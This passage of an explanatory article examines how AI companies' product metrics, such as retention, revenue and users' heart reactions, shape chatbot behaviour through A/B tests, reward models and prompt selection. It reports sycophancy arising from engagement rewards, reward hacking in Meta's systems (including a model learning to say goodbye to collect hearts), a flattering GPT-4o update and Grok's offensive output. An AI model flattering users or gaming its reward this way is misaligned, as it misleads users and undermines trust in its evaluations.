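# How Internal Product Metrics at AI Companies Shape the Behavior of Deployed Models

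## How can a company's metrics change what its AI model says?

A product metric is a number that a company tracks to judge how well a product is doing. For a chatbot, it might be the number of daily users, the share who return a week later, the proportion of answers that get a thumbs-up, or subscription revenue. Long before chatbots existed, companies used such metrics to make decisions about websites and phone apps, such as where to place a button. With a chatbot, metrics can also influence what the model says, including whether it contradicts a user, how long its answers are, and whether it lets a conversation end.

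Metrics influence a model through routine product decisions. A company gives a team a target, such as raising the share of users who return. The team builds changes that might raise it, tests them on a sample of users, and presents the results at a meeting where the company decides what to launch. The company can also use the same metrics to train the model itself.

### Targets, tests and launch decisions

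Most companies track many metrics and rank them. The north star metric is the one a company tells its staff to put first. *Organizational Metrics for Online Controlled Experiments* (2023), a set of notes on a textbook, uses the term "true north metrics" for numbers that represent an organization's core priorities. A north star metric can take months to change, but an experiment usually runs for days or weeks, and Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) write in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* that its metrics must be measurable within that time. Teams therefore rely on a proxy metric, a measurable number that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure.

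A common proxy is retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. The exact definition affects who is counted. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions about data, counts the users who return exactly seven days after their first active day, so a person who comes back on days three, five and eight counts as lost.

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot that gives mental health support. The company ultimately wants users to get better, which clinicians can measure with questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 for depression. But surveys burden users, and the results become biased when some users stop answering. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) instead optimized a proxy, next-day retention, because the software logs it automatically. They defend the choice with evidence that Ash users who engage more also improve more on the PHQ-9. That evidence is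 an association, and people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep using an app.

To find out whether a change moves a metric, companies run an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the metrics. Chance alone decides who gets which version, so analysts can attribute any gap too large for luck to the change itself. Meta, which runs AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, typically gives a new model to 10% of users and the current model to another 10%, then reads the results after a week, according to Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*. The result is a percentage called lift:

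lift = 100 × (test group's average ÷ control group's average − 1)

Without random assignment, the same calculation is much weaker evidence of what caused a change. The retention figure in *Sports Agent* was 2.39 times as high in October 2026 as in July, but the effect of the improved system can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed between the two months.

Meta's team looks mainly at two averages. Engagement breadth is the average share of days, or other intervals, in the test period when a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of use per person, counting only people who used the product at all. If a change drives away light users, depth can rise because the heavy users remain in the average. A team that tracked only depth could therefore mistake the loss of those users for an increase in engagement.

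When metrics disagree, a company can weigh them using an overall evaluation criterion, a single number that serves as a proxy for everything important or combines several weighted metrics. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) points out that designing one generally takes long research and agreement across the company. Companies also set guardrail metrics, typically ones like page load time, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever it gains elsewhere. *A dirty dozen* (2017), a summary of work by Dmitriev and colleagues at Microsoft, lists guardrails as a separate class from the metrics that define success.

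The launch decision draws on more than the A/B test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested new ChatGPT models at the time. OpenAI first ran automated evaluations, had experts chat with the new model, and ran safety evaluations, some of which were launch gates that a model had to pass before release. It then ran a small A/B test to collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. People weighed all these results when deciding whether to launch.

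### How a chat model is made

In pre-training, a chat model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The model can then continue almost any text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, engineers train it on examples of good answers written by people or other models.

Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the training system rates each one, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating is the reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to raise. In practice there are several signals. OpenAI mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answer. In its simplest form the combination is a weighted sum:

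reward = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × user approval + …

The weights matter as much as the list, because a model can give up a little on one signal to gain more on another.

A product metric does not fit into that formula as it stands. Retention is a fact about thousands of people over days, and reinforcement learning needs a score for one answer, at once. The missing piece is a reward model, a model trained to predict a score, such as the chance that a user will like a response. Nie and colleagues train one kind on pairs of answers that human annotators have ranked. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts the numbers so that they predict the annotators' choices:

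chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In a reward model trained on comparisons between responses, a one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Another kind of reward model is trained on what users do, such as whether they send another message within ten minutes. A company can use this second kind to train its AI model to improve a metric it tracks on a dashboard.

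The company gives the finished model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and adds features such as memory of earlier conversations.

### Where the metric gets in

Suppose a company that runs a chatbot tells a team to raise seven-day retention. Some of the chatbot's answers end with a question to the user, such as whether they would like a packing list, and others end without one.

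The company can spread the closing question without changing its training recipe, by choosing which finished model to launch. Suppose its engineers build a new version to improve travel advice, and by an accident of the training data that version also asks more closing questions. In an A/B test with 50,000 users in each group, 41.2% of the people with the new version return after seven days, against 40.0% of the others. That gap of 1.2 percentage points is a 3% lift, and with groups of that size chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 0.6 points. The people at the launch meeting approve the new version without mentioning closing questions, and all users then get more of them.

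Real updates also combine many changes. OpenAI often tests small training changes separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model for launch. The company accepts or rejects all the changes together, so selection is less precise than training on individual answers. But selection affects every behavior that the combined changes produce, including those no one thought to measure, and a company that frequently updates its product repeats this selection many times a year.

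A company can shape the model more directly by using the metric as a reward signal. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of two scores between 0 and 1: how good human raters would find an answer, and how likely the user is to reply. A plain answer scores 0.80 on quality and 0.50 on replies. The same answer with a question added at the end scores 0.78 and 0.70, because raters find the question slightly tiresome and people tend to answer questions. If replies carry 5% of the weight, the plain answer scores higher overall, 0.785 to 0.776. If they carry 20%, the answer with the question scores higher, 0.764 to 0.740. The two score equally when the weight is about 9%. An engineer who raised the weight from 5% to 20% would therefore change how the chatbot ends its answers, even without giving it any instructions about endings.

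Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) compared such weightings for Ash in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They trained a model to make 39 predictions about user behavior, added these up with hand-chosen weights, and used the total to pick among candidate answers in conversations with simulated users. Rewarding the predictions of a return visit raised predicted retention only about half as much as rewarding a mixture of 26 predictions, because the return-visit predictions barely differed between candidate answers. Rewarding user agreement alone produced 95% of the mixture's gain. It also led the simulated users to write shorter messages and disclose less about themselves.

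The researchers call that result sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. They judged the single-goal versions too risky to test on real users, so the 95% figure depends on a simulator and a second model's prediction of who would return. They did test the mixture on real users, after further training had built its preferences into the model, and it raised seven-day retention by 2.6 percentage points over three weeks.

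A company can also use a metric to choose the examples its model learns from. Suppose the invented company fine-tunes its model on past answers and, to keep only good ones, discards every answer that got no reply. At the start, 20% of answers end with a question. Users reply to 70% of those and to 50% of the rest, so 26% of the remaining examples end with a question. If each retrained model copies the proportion in its training set, the share rises to 33%, 41% and then 49% over the next three rounds, though each round looks like routine quality control. In Meta's version, the model writes several candidate answers, and Meta helps choose which ones go into the next training set using scores that include the predicted chance of a reply within ten minutes.

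Editing the system prompt can change a model's behavior without any of this. A line asking the chatbot to "offer a helpful next step" could make the closing question nearly mandatory overnight. In the *SAGE* project, AI agents studied Ash's conversations and proposed rewritten prompts, clinicians reviewed them, and an A/B test of about 48 hours compared next-day retention. The candidate with the largest gain replaced the old prompt, provided it had not done worse on checks for safety and sycophancy. Zhu and colleagues ran eight of these cycles, and seven produced a winner. The measured gains multiply to a 29.4% improvement, but choosing the largest of several noisy results favors candidates that got lucky. A statistical correction for this lowered the estimate to 13.2%.

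In the fourth cycle, the guardrail excluded a candidate prompt aimed at briefer replies. Its retention result was acceptable, but automated checks flagged 13.78% of its messages as sycophantic, compared with 2.72% under the existing prompt. Retention did not always favor flattery. The winning change in the fifth cycle was labeled "Honest over agreeable" and had one of the larger measured gains, 5.1%.

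Metrics can also shape a chatbot's behavior through the features around the model. Suggested follow-ups under each answer encourage the user to continue, even if the model doesn't end with a question. Memory carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next, so the chatbot can ask how yesterday's job interview went. If either feature raises retention in a test, the company has a reason to keep and extend it.

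In March 2026, OpenAI promised in its release notes that ChatGPT would use fewer endings such as "you'll never believe", according to *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news. Users had complained that these teasers were meant to drive engagement. They may have been right, but the wording alone doesn't show which route produced it, or whether a metric was involved. Feedback can also remove a behavior. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, OpenAI had presented the same model as a response to users' complaints about tone and needless refusals.

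### Behavior that nobody chose

No one at the invented company has to want a chatbot that uses questions to keep people talking. The manager who set the target may have believed that people return to a product because it helps them, and the engineers wanted better travel advice. Real cases can be similar. When OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, one of its model designers, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Even when no one intends the outcome, it isn't random, because if closing questions raise retention and the company keeps whatever raises retention, closing questions will spread.

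Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The chatbot's reply rate is an example. At first, people replied mostly when an answer interested them, so the rate was a fair indication of usefulness. After training has filled the answers with questions, many people reply because the chatbot asked them something, so the rate rises but becomes a poorer indication of usefulness.

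In training, raising the reward in a way that does not serve its purpose is usually called reward hacking. Nie and colleagues report that Meta's engineers ran into a version of it. A reward model preferred one update's answers to its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but engagement depth among real users fell by 2.9%. The engineers' A/B test exposed the problem because it measured engagement, which the reward model's preferences no longer matched. If an update raises engagement without being good for users, the same test will show a success.

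## Which numbers do AI companies steer by?

After an A/B test, a company has to decide which metrics matter most, and one that puts weekly users first may launch a different model from one that puts revenue first. AI companies seldom publish their internal targets, so much of the evidence comes from leaked memos and interviews with employees, many of them unnamed. The figures that companies publish for customers and investors are fairly good evidence of how many people use a product but weaker evidence of priorities, because a company can announce its number of monthly users without asking its staff to increase it.

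### OpenAI's years of counting users

OpenAI's history is the best documented. Before ChatGPT, its staff cared mainly about whether a new demonstration, such as the image generator DALL-E, impressed people. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the reporters that this "was controversial at the time", because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. OpenAI has since bought the measurement company.

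This evidence is strong because Turley spoke on the record about work he took part in. The reporters also interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, and write that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on August 4, 2025, OpenAI wrote that instead of measuring success by "time spent or clicks", it cared more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for." It also paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. OpenAI argued that people ChatGPT helps will want more from it and decide to subscribe. The same day, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

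If a company stops using time spent as a measure of success but keeps return rate, different users look valuable. Someone who asks ChatGPT one two-minute question every day uses it for only 14 minutes a week but counts as active on all seven days, while someone who talks to it for three hours on a Sunday counts as active on one. But a person who depends on the chatbot may use it for hours every day, and return rate doesn't distinguish that person from a satisfied user.

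Some OpenAI staff knew of this problem before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 they looked into Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide AI companions. Replika users later wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

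OpenAI also had internal numerical goals for growth. On the day of the August statement, Turley announced that ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company wanted one billion by the end of the year and missed that target, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Four unnamed employees said that an October 2025 alert called "Code Orange" included a goal for daily users. A company can pursue more users without wanting longer sessions, so these goals are consistent with the statement about time spent. But they made the number of returning users a target for staff as well as a sign that the product was useful.

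In early December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo that the Wall Street Journal obtained. He asked for urgent improvements to ChatGPT's personalization, speed and reliability, and to the range of questions it could answer, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*. The company held daily calls and temporarily moved people between teams. Turley said the team was focused on growing ChatGPT and making it feel "more intuitive and personal."

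Google was the main reason for the alarm. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) cites estimates that visits to Google's Gemini website rose 14.3% in November, to 1.35 billion, while visits to ChatGPT fell to 5.84 billion, the second monthly decline of the year. OpenAI planned to keep the code red in force for eight weeks. Meanwhile it postponed products it had been counting on for revenue, including advertising, an expanded shopping service and, to a lesser extent, agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

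According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Altman also called for "better use of user signals". Tangermann interprets this as a decision to pursue engagement even if the models become more sycophantic. The phrase alone doesn't establish that, because user signals could include thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers or return visits, and a company could use them to find slow and unreliable answers, which Altman also wanted to fix.

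His other, more specific aim was for OpenAI to be "at the top of things like LM arena", a public leaderboard where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A company can climb that leaderboard by giving correct answers, but also by giving answers that merely look better to users.

### Revenue becomes the north star

A year after delaying sources of revenue to improve ChatGPT, OpenAI told its staff to put revenue first. On December 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a memo that the north star would be "time-discounted revenue", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. Brockman called weekly users one of the proxy metrics that "require a second step to turn into revenue". He asked staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it, and to plan most projects around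 six months instead of two years.

OpenAI told staff in a memo that revenue is its new "North Star". The company expects to list its shares on the stock market in 2027, and at the end of November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below an internal target. Bloomberg and CNBC first reported the memo, which OpenAI had not published. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) reproduces several passages at length, so there is good evidence of what Brockman asked for, but much less of how teams have responded.

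Time-discounted revenue is the present value of the revenue a company expects to receive. It is not a generally accepted metric, as Yildirim (2026) points out in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*, but the standard way to calculate a present value is:

time-discounted revenue = R₁ ÷ (1 + d) + R₂ ÷ (1 + d)² + R₃ ÷ (1 + d)³ + …

Here R₁ is the revenue expected one year from now, R₂ is the revenue expected two years from now, and d is the discount rate, which sets how much less a company values money that arrives later.

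The choice of discount rate can reverse a decision. Suppose one project would earn $10 million in six months and another $20 million in three years. At 10% a year, the quick project is worth $9.5 million today and the slow one $15.0 million. At 50%, the quick one is worth $8.2 million and the slow one $5.9 million. The two are equal at about 32%. OpenAI has not published its rate, but Brockman's advice about six-month projects favors quick returns whatever the rate. He made exceptions for long-term work such as drug development with AI, and for keeping OpenAI's reasoning models at the frontier.

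There is a good case for judging teams by revenue instead of weekly users. Weekly users matter to a business because some will eventually pay or see advertisements, but a team can raise weekly users without either happening. If a new feature attracts 10 million people and 1% of them take out a $20 monthly subscription, it brings in $2 million a month. If another feature attracts nobody new but persuades 200,000 existing users to subscribe, it brings in $4 million. A team judged by weekly users would prefer the first feature, although the second earns twice as much. Paying also takes more commitment than opening a free app, so revenue may be better evidence that people value the product.

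But a metric that is closer to the company's goal isn't necessarily closer to the user's. A person may keep a subscription because it helps, because they have grown attached to the chatbot, or because they forgot to cancel. Brockman told staff to accept the commercial pressures that go with running a disciplined business but to "resist those which get in the way of the mission." Staff therefore have to judge for themselves which pressures to resist, and they have a metric for the business but not for the mission.

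The change also directs work toward people who can pay. About 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly 8%, have a paid subscription. *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) quotes Brockman acknowledging that OpenAI would sometimes build for "people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before bringing it to everyone else. Neely, who writes for business buyers, expects the release order and prices of features to change, but expects the free and cheap tiers to remain. OpenAI still plans to increase its weekly users, according to an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg.

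How much free users lose depends partly on how much computing power is available. Earlier in 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote to staff that the company's biggest bottleneck was capacity, not demand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products*. During such a shortage, computing power that serves a large business contract is unavailable for free conversations. More than 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work in mid-2025, up from 53% a year earlier, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the United Nations University's summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. A student who uses the free version to understand algebra may benefit a great deal but add almost nothing to revenue.

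Yildirim concludes from the memo that safety is not OpenAI's key priority before the listing. She contrasts the memo with Altman's explanation in September that OpenAI was delaying the listing because it needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its business. Her conclusion goes further than the evidence. Brockman was ranking business metrics, and a company can put revenue first among those and still hold back an unsafe model. The memo does make holding back a model harder to defend inside the company, because a delayed launch counts directly against revenue, which staff are now supposed to put first.

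### Google, xAI, Meta and Anthropic

There is less evidence about other companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, up from 450 million in July. Kahn and colleagues compare this with ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, but a monthly total includes people who open the app only once a month, and most weekly totals leave them out. Alphabet's figure comes from its own financial results, so it is reliable as a count, but it doesn't show whether Google's teams have to raise that number or a different one.

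Court documents give a more candid view of Google, though they concern its older advertising business. In October 2018 emails that the Department of Justice (2023) published, Google managers disagreed about whether the revenue plan was "sandbagging", or set low enough to beat easily. One participant wrote that the revenue team's own forecast was roughly $2 billion above the plan. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, called the idea of sandbagging "laughably off, this time" and wrote that engineers and product managers were quitting over what they saw as "lip service". The emails predate Gemini by years and contain nothing about how Google trains it. They are evidence that a revenue plan can affect the staff who build a product as well as those who sell it.

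xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X. Elon Musk controls both. In January 2024 Musk promoted X's growth with an unusual measure, the total number of seconds people spent on the platform. The seven-day average was 360.7 billion, according to Robison (2024), or about 100 million hours. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, added that new users were "becoming heavy users 3 times faster than before." Like engagement depth, a total of this kind can rise while people leave. Musk was describing a social network, however, and his choice of measure there is weak evidence about how xAI judges Grok.

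The best figures on Grok come from the filing that SpaceX, which now includes xAI, made before going public. Chowdhry reports in *SpaceX* that Grok had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, or about 21% of X's 550 million users. The count covers people who use Grok features within X, so it may include many who never set out to use a chatbot. Grok and X subscriptions together brought in about $365 million in 2025. Companies have legal reasons to be careful with such figures, but they write the filings for investors and need not disclose their product teams' targets.

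Meta's engineers have published the engagement measures they use to compare versions of its AI characters, so the evidence about Meta is unusually direct. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, competes with OpenAI mainly for business customers, and its revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. A late-2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, had already put Anthropic ahead in the business market, with 40% to OpenAI's 27%, but OpenAI disputed it.

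Revenue can also be less precise than it looks. In her 2026 memo, Dresser accused Anthropic of using an "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo*. This is a rival's claim, but any company that steers by revenue has to settle what counts as revenue. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use an AI model and the provider keeps $20, the AI company may record revenue of $100 or $80, depending on the contract and the accounting rules.

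### What each number rewards

In one of OpenAI's own examples, a person asks ChatGPT to explain their lab results. A short, accurate explanation and a good question for the doctor might be all they need. That answer would score well on task completion and poorly on time spent. Its effect on the other metrics would depend on how the person felt about it and whether they had a reason to come back.

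| Metric | What can raise it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Absorbing conversations, but also slow or incomplete answers | Time the user saved, and whether they got what they needed |
| Return rate | Usefulness, habit, attachment, or a problem that is still unsolved | Why people came back, and the value of solving a problem for good |
| Satisfaction | Answers that are helpful, pleasant or flattering | Mistakes the user can't detect, later effects, and people who give no rating |
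| Task completion | Finishing a well-defined job | Conversations with no clear end point, and side effects of the work |
| Revenue | Whatever people or companies will pay for | Benefits to people who don't pay, and harm that costs the company nothing |

OpenAI's August statement combined several of these. The company cared most about whether users had done what they came for, which is closest to task completion but difficult to observe in an ordinary conversation. Someone who closes the app after reading about their lab results may be reassured or may have given up. A return visit is much easier to record, so a team under pressure may rely on return rate even if everyone agrees it matters less.

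Revenue depends on how a company charges, and with subscriptions it depends heavily on retention. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 20 months and a $20 monthly plan brings in $400. If 4% cancel, it lasts 25 months and brings in $500. A team that pursues revenue therefore still has a strong reason to keep people coming back. Bloomberg reported that subscriber defections were a challenge for OpenAI in early 2026.

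Advertising moves the revenue target back toward something closer to time spent. A person who uses ChatGPT more can see more advertisements, so each extra conversation may earn money even if the person never subscribes. OpenAI said in December 2026 that its advertising business was growing fast. Advertising eases the worry that a revenue target will lead the company to neglect free users, but it also gives the company a financial reason to want more of their attention. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI argued that its goals matched its users' because helpful answers lead to subscriptions, an argument that is weaker for advertising income.

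Many business customers pay according to how much text a model reads and writes, measured in tokens, or pieces of words. Revenue from these customers can rise because the model does more useful work, or because it uses more text to do the same work. Customers who notice the waste may switch to a cheaper model, which limits how much a company can earn from it.

OpenAI has also begun letting some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Flattery and extra conversation then earn OpenAI nothing unless they help complete the task. But if the contract counts a support request as handled whenever the person stops replying, OpenAI will also be paid for people who gave up.

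### From a target to a model's behavior

Even when a target is well documented, showing that it changed a model requires evidence that it affected a launch decision or the model's training. The timing of a release can be misleading. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about a week after news of the code red, but Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model had been in the works for months and that its timing was not directly related. She did say that the extra resources and focus had helped the launch, so the memo may have affected how quickly or how well the company finished the work, which is a much smaller effect than changing what the model was trained to do.

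Grok links a growth goal to a chatbot's character more directly. Musk tried to make it "edgier" to drive growth on X, according to the news site The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting. Grok then produced antisemitic and racist responses, and several senior researchers left. If that account of his motive is right, the wish for growth changed how the model behaved. But xAI may not have used a growth metric to train Grok or choose between versions, since an executive can ask for a different tone because he expects it to be popular, without testing whether it is.

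The December 2026 revenue memo is too recent to have had a visible effect on any model. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 when Brockman wrote to staff, so the way that model talks to people reflects earlier priorities. If the new north star changes ChatGPT's behavior, the earliest signs may be in which projects get computing power and which features reach paying customers first, before its answers change.

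## What happens when users' reactions become the training reward?

Engineers at Chai, Meta and Cursor have each publicly explained how they turned users' reactions into a score for choosing answers or training models. These accounts make it easier to see how a metric affects a chatbot's behavior than leaked growth targets do, since outsiders can rarely connect those targets to the way a chatbot talks. The engineers chose what to publish, so the worst failures may be missing, but their reports still contain some unflattering numbers.

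### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company used its users' behavior in place of paid annotators. Chai wanted to raise day-30 retention, the share of users who return 30 days after their first conversation. Each test of retention takes a month, so the engineers looked for quicker signs of engagement in their conversation logs. The simplest rule labeled a chatbot's message engaging if the user replied to it, and another labeled it unengaging if the user pressed the button that asks for a different answer. The engineers trained reward models to predict these labels, using a dataset of 50 million partial conversations.

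Without changing the chatbot's own training, Chai had it write several candidate replies at each turn (four in the early experiments) and showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N selection, can only pick replies that the chatbot would sometimes have written anyway. But in A/B tests it lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised day-30 retention by more than 30%, which would, for example, take the number of new users still active on day 30 from 10 in every 100 to about 13. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added roughly 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

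Conversation length and retention rose together at Chai, but they don't always. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's Zo chatbot, found that the people who had the longest conversations started fewer conversations. The Zo study compared different kinds of people, while Chai assigned users to versions at random, so both results can be true. A company that trains for longer conversations still has to check retention separately, as Chai did.

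### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Chai's engineers saw selection as a first step toward retraining the chatbot itself. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta retrained Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant. Users can press and hold a Meta AI message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and they do so for about one message in a thousand.

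Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of their link to retention. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were active 8 to 14 days later. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down ratings. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant that first day, but it can't show that hearts, or the answers that received them, caused anyone to return. People who already like the assistant may both leave more hearts and return more often.

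Ten percentage points is also a very large difference for a reaction that people leave on 0.1% of messages. Meta's most heavily trained version raised the rate by 0.028 percentage points. Even if the relationship were entirely causal, that rise would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. The researchers reported how their training affected the rate of hearts and left training for retention to future work.

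The engineers trained their reward model, P[Love], to predict the probability that an answer receives a heart. They used a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and a tenth of the examples had hearts. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to refusals, including justified ones, because people seldom give them hearts. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the engineers relied on a separate safety reward to offset this.

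They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's own language models. Every version had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on Love was 0 in one version, 0.1 in the moderate version (about 9% of the total weight) and 0.3 in the aggressive version (about 23%). Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts: instructions and reasoning problems for helpfulness, attempts to provoke harmful answers for safety, and prompts from real users for Love. The language model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it toward the one with the best score.

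Meta tested all three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts per version. The table combines those results with scores from automated tests.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
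| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, because its margin of error runs from less than 1% to almost 19%. Even that range is probably too narrow, since the calculation treats every message as independent, although one person can leave many hearts.

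### What the hearts cost

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", and they make a similar claim in their conclusion. But in the results section they write that "helpfulness and safety regress" as the Love weight increases, and their numbers support this. The version that gained 28% had the largest loss of helpfulness, so the introduction's claim about helpfulness and safety fits, at most, the moderate version.

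The researchers put the loss at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero. Under the formula for comparing two answers, the 0.25-point gap between the baseline and the aggressive version means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. Most users would struggle to notice either difference in a single conversation, but across millions of conversations the larger one is a clear decline.

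The safety result is harder to judge. Violations rose by about an eighth in the moderate version, but tripling the Love weight did not raise them further, and the researchers give no margin of error. The moderate version also refused slightly fewer harmless requests. Both changes would occur if the model had become less willing to refuse requests of any kind, as one would expect when the reward model gives refusals lower scores.

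The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The share of responses that received a heart reaction rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Answers stayed about the same length, because the engineers had checked in advance that P[Love], the predicted probability of a heart reaction, was not much higher for long answers.

Training still rewarded a different shortcut, which was saying goodbye. People often leave a heart on a friendly message at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The model therefore said goodbye more often, including with the phrase "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye at every turn. In another, the model answered a user's greeting by saying it had been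 nice chatting.

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas a reward for getting replies would tend to add questions to the ends of answers. Meta had picked hearts because they were linked to users returning, but training on them produced a model that tended to end conversations early. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this could hurt engagement in the long run.

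The researchers classed the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking because it did not repeat its goodbyes, although its rate of "bye" had almost tripled. That classification is a matter of judgment. They dealt with the problem by trying several Love weights and avoiding the highest. For future work, they proposed counting Love only for answers that already had a high helpfulness score. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation would then earn nothing, even though such messages tend to attract hearts.

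Meta's team also saw a use for P[Love] as a launch gate. They scored ten earlier models on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each model's average with the change in hearts it had produced in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A company could therefore block a model likely to lower the rate of hearts before any user saw it. The researchers recommend doing this only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. However, none of the ten models had been trained on hearts, and P[Love] may be less reliable for a model that has learned to score well on it.

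### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

The team behind Meta's AI characters made the reward depend less directly on users' reactions. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions built from another Llama model between early 2024 and spring 2025. The public used the last eight, V8 to V15.

Each round began with conversations from the version then in use. Software removed private and unsafe material, dropped near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators compared pairs of replies, picked the more engaging one and rewrote poor ones. Meta trained reward models on those judgments, used them to select good examples for fine-tuning, and then ran reinforcement learning. It put the new version through automated tests and an A/B test, released it, and used its conversations to start the next round. Because the characters talk to so many people, Meta could repeat this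 every month or two.

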